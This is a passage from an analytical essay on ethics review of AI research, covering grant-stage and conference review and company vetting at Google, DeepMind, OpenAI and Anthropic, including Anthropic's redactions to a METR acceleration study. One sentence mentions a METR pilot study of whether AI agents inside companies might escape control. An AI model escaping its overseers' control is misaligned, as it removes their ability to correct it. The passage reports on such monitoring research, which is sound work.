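No other university appears to have copied the ESR, although its founders said in 2021 that they were eager to work with universities and companies elsewhere. The workload may be one reason. Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. In its letter, Stanford HAI suggested that the NSF could add one or two suitable experts to the panels that already judge proposals, rather than create separate panels. The NSF already requires applicants to describe how their work could benefit society, and they could describe possible harms in the same place.

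The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme reviewed the ethics of proposals at the funding stage. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the programme limited the work involved. Applicants completed a checklist, and at the European Research Council, staff first looked through proposals that raised no immediate concern. At least two outside experts examined those that needed a full screening, and only serious or complex cases went on to a deeper assessment. A university could use similar stages to save its panel's time. However, the people who do the initial sorting may miss the cases that need an expert, a risk that NeurIPS encountered.

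### Early review and late review

A grant panel would review the voice-cloning project, perhaps proposed as a way to restore patients' voices from old recordings, before anyone knew how much speech the method would need. If it needed three hours of studio recordings, fraudsters could seldom use it. The panel could suggest general safeguards, but it couldn't know that five seconds would be enough. A conference reviewer would read that figure in the abstract. By then the team would have trained the model and might have posted the paper and code online, so rejecting the paper would remove little of the danger.

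| | Review at submission | Review at funding |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers know | The method and its results | The plan |
| What authors can easily change | Wording, and any release that hasn't yet happened | The question, the data and the design |
| What authors lose if they refuse | A publication | The money for the project |
| What it misses | Work never submitted to the conference | Work that needs no grant from the programme |

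Early review appears to change research more often than later review. At Stanford, 58% of the researchers surveyed said it had influenced their design, while Nishi and colleagues found relevant changes to methods or procedures in 17% of the resubmitted papers in their ICLR sample. One would expect a difference in this direction, since changing a plan is easier than repeating an experiment. Its size means little, though, because the percentages measure different things. Researchers may report an influence that no outsider could detect, and the ICLR papers had all been submitted unsuccessfully at least once.

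Late review also covers company research that needs no grant. In 2020, 6% of NeurIPS papers had only company authors, and another 32% had authors from both companies and universities.

The ESR can examine every project that its partner wants to fund, so it doesn't depend on reviewers to flag concerns. A conference could hardly do the same. NeurIPS had recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, but it would have needed about 3,650 to give each of its 9,122 submissions two ethics reviews, with five papers per reviewer.

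Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require a short ethics submission early in a project, before authors may submit the full paper. This would bring early review to researchers who don't need a grant, including those at companies. It could also delay anyone whose results came unexpectedly, and authors might describe their plans too vaguely for reviewers to say anything useful. Projects would still need a later check. Margaret Levi, a political scientist and another of the ESR's founders, said her team was considering how to help researchers who discover new implications during their work. In the voice-cloning project, the right moment for a later check would have been when the team first found that five seconds were enough, before it had shown the result to anyone else.

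### Predictions that nobody has checked

None of these studies measured whether real-world harm fell. Ashurst and colleagues counted words, Bengio and colleagues counted flags, Nishi and colleagues compared versions of papers, and Bernstein and colleagues asked researchers about their own projects. A conference could improve on all these measures even if fraudsters used its papers as much as before.

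None of them has tested whether the harms reviewers feared later occurred. NeurIPS records could be used for a first test. Flagged papers made up 2.9% of submissions in 2021, so if flags did not predict misuse, flagged papers should also make up about 2.9% of the submissions from that year that people later misused. A share of 20% would show real foresight, even though reviewers would have missed most of the misused papers. Only the organisers could easily run this test, because NeurIPS keeps the flags private. They would also have to trace misuse back to particular papers, which is difficult because criminals rarely say which papers they used.

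Success would also be hard to recognise. If a reviewer warns that a tool could help stalkers and the researchers remove the dangerous feature, no stalker can use it, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A funder could test whether review prevents harm by choosing at random which of its projects to review and comparing their outcomes over several years. With 160 projects, the number Stanford reviewed in about five years, serious misuse would probably be too rare for the comparison to show any effect.

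Reviewers could instead make predictions precise enough to check. An ethics reviewer might estimate a 20% chance that, within three years, police or journalists will report a fraud that used a voice cloned from a few seconds of speech. If about ten of fifty predictions given a 20% chance came true, funders and conferences would have good reason to trust that reviewer's other estimates.

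## Whether companies can review their own research fairly

A company reviewer may ignore a harm they foresee if the paper would make money for their employer, or may call a paper harmful when it would only embarrass the company. Large companies already check their researchers' papers before release, so the fairness of these reviews depends largely on what they check for. The surveys reached too few researchers at frontier companies to show what those researchers think of the checks. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, internal documents and outside assessors.

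A company may hold a paper back to protect the public from misuse, to protect its own reputation, or to keep a valuable method from competitors. Often all three motives lead to the same decision. A company that withholds the voice-cloning model described earlier keeps it from fraudsters, avoids news stories blaming it for a fraud, and leaves its rivals to train their own. An outsider who sees only the decision can't tell which motive mattered, and the authors can't either if their manager doesn't explain. Critics of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 had the same difficulty.

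Other papers separate the motives better:

| Finding | To protect the public | To protect the company's reputation | To keep a commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice | Withhold the model | Withhold the model | Withhold the model |
| The company's own video recommendations spread falsehoods | Publish | Withhold or soften | Little reason either way |
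| Language models can be trained more cheaply | Publish, unless faster AI progress is itself dangerous | Publish | Withhold |

### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020, Google introduced a "sensitive topics" review and asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up topics such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

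A reviewer concerned only with harm might have chosen those topics too, but the list in Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) also included the oil industry, insurance, telecoms and bias in Google's own services. Research on oil or insurance seldom helps criminals, though it may annoy customers or regulators. People whom a Google service treats unfairly usually benefit when research on that bias is published.

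Google gave its staff a mix of motives for the new review. According to an internal page quoted by the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin, seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Google added the review to a standard check for problems such as leaked trade secrets. All three motives could therefore affect the same paper before publication, and its authors might not know which one had caused a change.

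In one case the motive is fairly clear. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation technology, which YouTube uses to choose videos for its viewers, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". According to Hasnain's excerpt from the Reuters report, a draft had raised concerns that the technology can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The researchers changed this before publication. The manager also told them not to hide from "the real challenges", and editors often ask for a more balanced tone. But nobody could use a general warning about polarisation to hurt anyone, so preventing misuse can't explain the request.

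Google declined to comment to Reuters. The documents and interviews are good evidence that some managers pressed for milder wording, but three known cases don't show how often it happened.

The report appeared in the same month as a dispute over the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said that Google had fired her over the paper, and TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* connects her allegation with the new review. Google said that she had resigned, and that the paper fell short of its standards because it ignored relevant research.

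Reviewers often ask authors to cite more of the literature, and Google's reviewers may have been right to ask. But Google was also building large language models, and a company with such a stake can't easily show an author that its scientific objection is sincere, even when it is. The conference's own reviewers could have judged whether the paper cited enough of the literature without a stake in Google's products.

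### Commercial vetting at Google DeepMind

The *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. In Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini model look worse than others. A longer excerpt on the technology site Slashdot (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.

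One researcher could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, which investors saw as a threat to Google. This shows why a company would want to keep such a paper private, and how much other researchers would have lost if it had. The head of the start-up Iris.ai warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the new rules would stifle innovation.

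A company that pays for research can reasonably want some advantage from it, and a commercial embargo wrongs no one if the company says that it is commercial. A six-month embargo may even prevent some misuse by accident, since OpenAI kept its public lead with GPT-2 for about that long. But an embargo on strategic papers is a poor way to prevent misuse, because it would delay a paper on a harmless way to speed up training but not one that helped stalkers and had no commercial value.

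These accounts come from people who spoke to a journalist about rules that affected their own careers. Scientists who didn't mind the vetting had less reason to talk. Even so, the complaint in these accounts about papers that show Gemini in a bad light closely resembles what Reuters found at Google five years earlier.

### Economic research at OpenAI

Research on jobs and wages is a useful test of a company's motives for withholding research, because criminals can't misuse an estimate of how many jobs AI will replace. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, based on four anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's possible harm to the economy. The sources said this contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team, including the economist Tom Cunningham,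 who left in September 2025. In a farewell message described in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote of a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, and that the team did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits. Briefly's summary of the WIRED article quotes a memo to staff from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He didn't want the company to avoid hard subjects, but wrote that because OpenAI itself puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

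Kwon's argument supports publishing proposals alongside bad news, since it is reasonable to expect a company that causes a problem to help solve it. But the argument gives little reason to delay the news. If researchers must wait until the company has a solution, governments and workers lose time they could have used to prepare their own.

The evidence that OpenAI suppressed research is weaker than in the Google example. People often leave jobs for several reasons, and a researcher who preferred the old remit can see a wider one as interference. Comparing a withheld draft with what OpenAI eventually published would provide much better evidence.

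### Anthropic's redactions to the METR study

Cunningham now works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, according to his METR staff page, *Tom Cunningham*. In November 2026 METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. In this case Anthropic reviewed another organization's research about Anthropic itself.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that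 METR had found most informative.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

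Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, explained the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right trade-off.

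Both of his reasons could apply to the same page. A method that doubles the pace of research is valuable to a rival and, if rapid progress is dangerous, also dangerous in the rival's hands. A company that believes this will see almost any trade secret about training as a safety risk too. It never has to choose between the two motives, so outsiders can't see which one it would follow if they conflicted.

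Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much", and reports that the redactions particularly frustrated critics who already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR itself wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes an exchange that shows how redactions can limit outside review. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Anthropic had trained its recent model Mythos in a much bigger run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for this, he estimated from the published test scores that the pace of progress had risen about 1.4 times, rather than doubling. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that METR had relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted.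 As a result, Ord can't examine that evidence and METR can't use it to rebut him.

Anthropic may also have wanted to protect its reputation. It was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong interest in how the report looked. But it let METR publish the conclusion that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration, so it probably wasn't simply deleting whatever was embarrassing. However, investors may like to hear that a company's research has doubled its pace, so the main finding wasn't clearly bad for Anthropic.

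OpenAI's conduct in the same month is some evidence that such heavy redactions are unnecessary. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and, on a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI also released figures on how well its models had learned to predict text over time and asked other companies to do the same. However, OpenAI chose which data to publish, and a company with a modest speed-up may have fewer valuable methods to reveal.

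### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration still below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

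The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3, which would have left much more time before the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

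Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's direction and the safety report was about a single model.

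The public would probably not have learned how close the August estimate was to 2 if no outsider had read the private report. METR's access was valuable even though METR couldn't publish most of what it saw.

### From reviewing papers to reviewing models

Anthropic's threshold is part of a newer kind of review, which assesses models instead of papers. In a safety framework, a company sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them before deployment, and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. It then reports the test results in a system card, a document published with the model. By December 2025, several companies had such frameworks, and METR had published an updated comparison of their common elements.

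This is more demanding than the hour of discussion in the 2019 survey's definition, because the company has to run tests and commit in advance to how it will interpret the results. It also makes sense for companies that publish less, since a model can do harm even if no paper describes it. But a company can follow its framework fully and still have no rule for papers. If its researchers described the voice-cloning method in a paper without releasing a product, a review triggered by deployment would not happen. Conference reviewers might flag the paper, but only if the researchers submitted it.

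The conflict of interest also remains, because the company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides when to report. If the report comes out after a model's release, nobody can use it to decide whether to release the model. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by delaying the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

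Promises to slow down are just as hard to check. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see when training began. Its author does believe that Anthropic moved something, less because of the company's assurance than because it had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

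Outside reviewers have begun to test companies' claims about their models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review and an updated version that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

Companies don't always redact such work heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because a rival gains less from learning how a company supervises its models than how it trains them.

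### Remedies and what they cost

Written criteria would be the easiest remedy. A company could require reviewers to record whether they want a change to prevent misuse, protect a trade secret, correct an error or protect the company's reputation. It could still withhold trade secrets, but it would have to record that as the reason. In the recommendation study, the manager would have had to explain what harm a less positive tone could cause. Reviewers could give a false reason, and the METR case shows that even a sincere reviewer may have two reasons at once. Criteria therefore work better if someone later checks how reviewers applied them.

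A record of refusals would make that possible. Suppose a company reviews 400 papers a year, 40 of which criticise its own products, and that it blocks or delays 10 of the critical papers and 18 of the others:

| | Papers | Blocked or delayed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of the company's products | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All others | 360 | 18 | 5% |

The company would have to explain the fivefold difference, though it wouldn't prove bias, since critical papers may need more fact-checking. The company could publish these totals without drawing attention to a dangerous paper, because they don't reveal what any paper contains. The main weakness is that researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper, so a company that frightened its staff enough could report no refusals.

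Outside reviewers can examine individual decisions, as METR has done for risk reports. In a pilot review, it commented on Anthropic's redactions (METR, 2025). In its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). An outsider could do the same for a withheld paper and publish only a verdict on whether the company's reason was sound.

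Outside review by four people over 11 weeks takes up to 44 person-weeks for a single study, so companies could arrange it only for disputed or very risky papers. Reviewers also have to protect what they learn. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover even the existence of some relationships with companies.

Independence is harder to secure than secrecy. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access and free use of their models, which they can withdraw. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the November study's co-authors a job during the project, and that the co-author declined. METR's updated policy would require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. After its 2025 pilot, it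 warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

A legal right of access would prevent the company from choosing or dismissing its examiner. The blogger thezvi, for instance, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full METR report. Lawmakers could then check the evidence without publishing it. However, every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and few lawmakers could interpret the data without expert help.

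Authors also need to be able to appeal to people outside the product, legal and public relations departments, who should decide soon enough that the authors don't miss their conference. If three people spent four hours on each of the 28 refusals in the example above, the appeals would take 336 hours, less than a fifth of one person's working year, which is little time for a large company. But if the panel's members depend on the same managers for promotion, they may just refuse again.

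The last remedy is to protect work that criticises the company. Under such a rule, legal and communications staff could correct errors and remove trade secrets, but could not change an author's conclusions or tone. Managers could still close the team or hire less critical people if its research embarrassed the company, so the rule would have to protect researchers' jobs as well as their papers. Universities could employ the critics instead, but the critics would still need data that only the company can give them.
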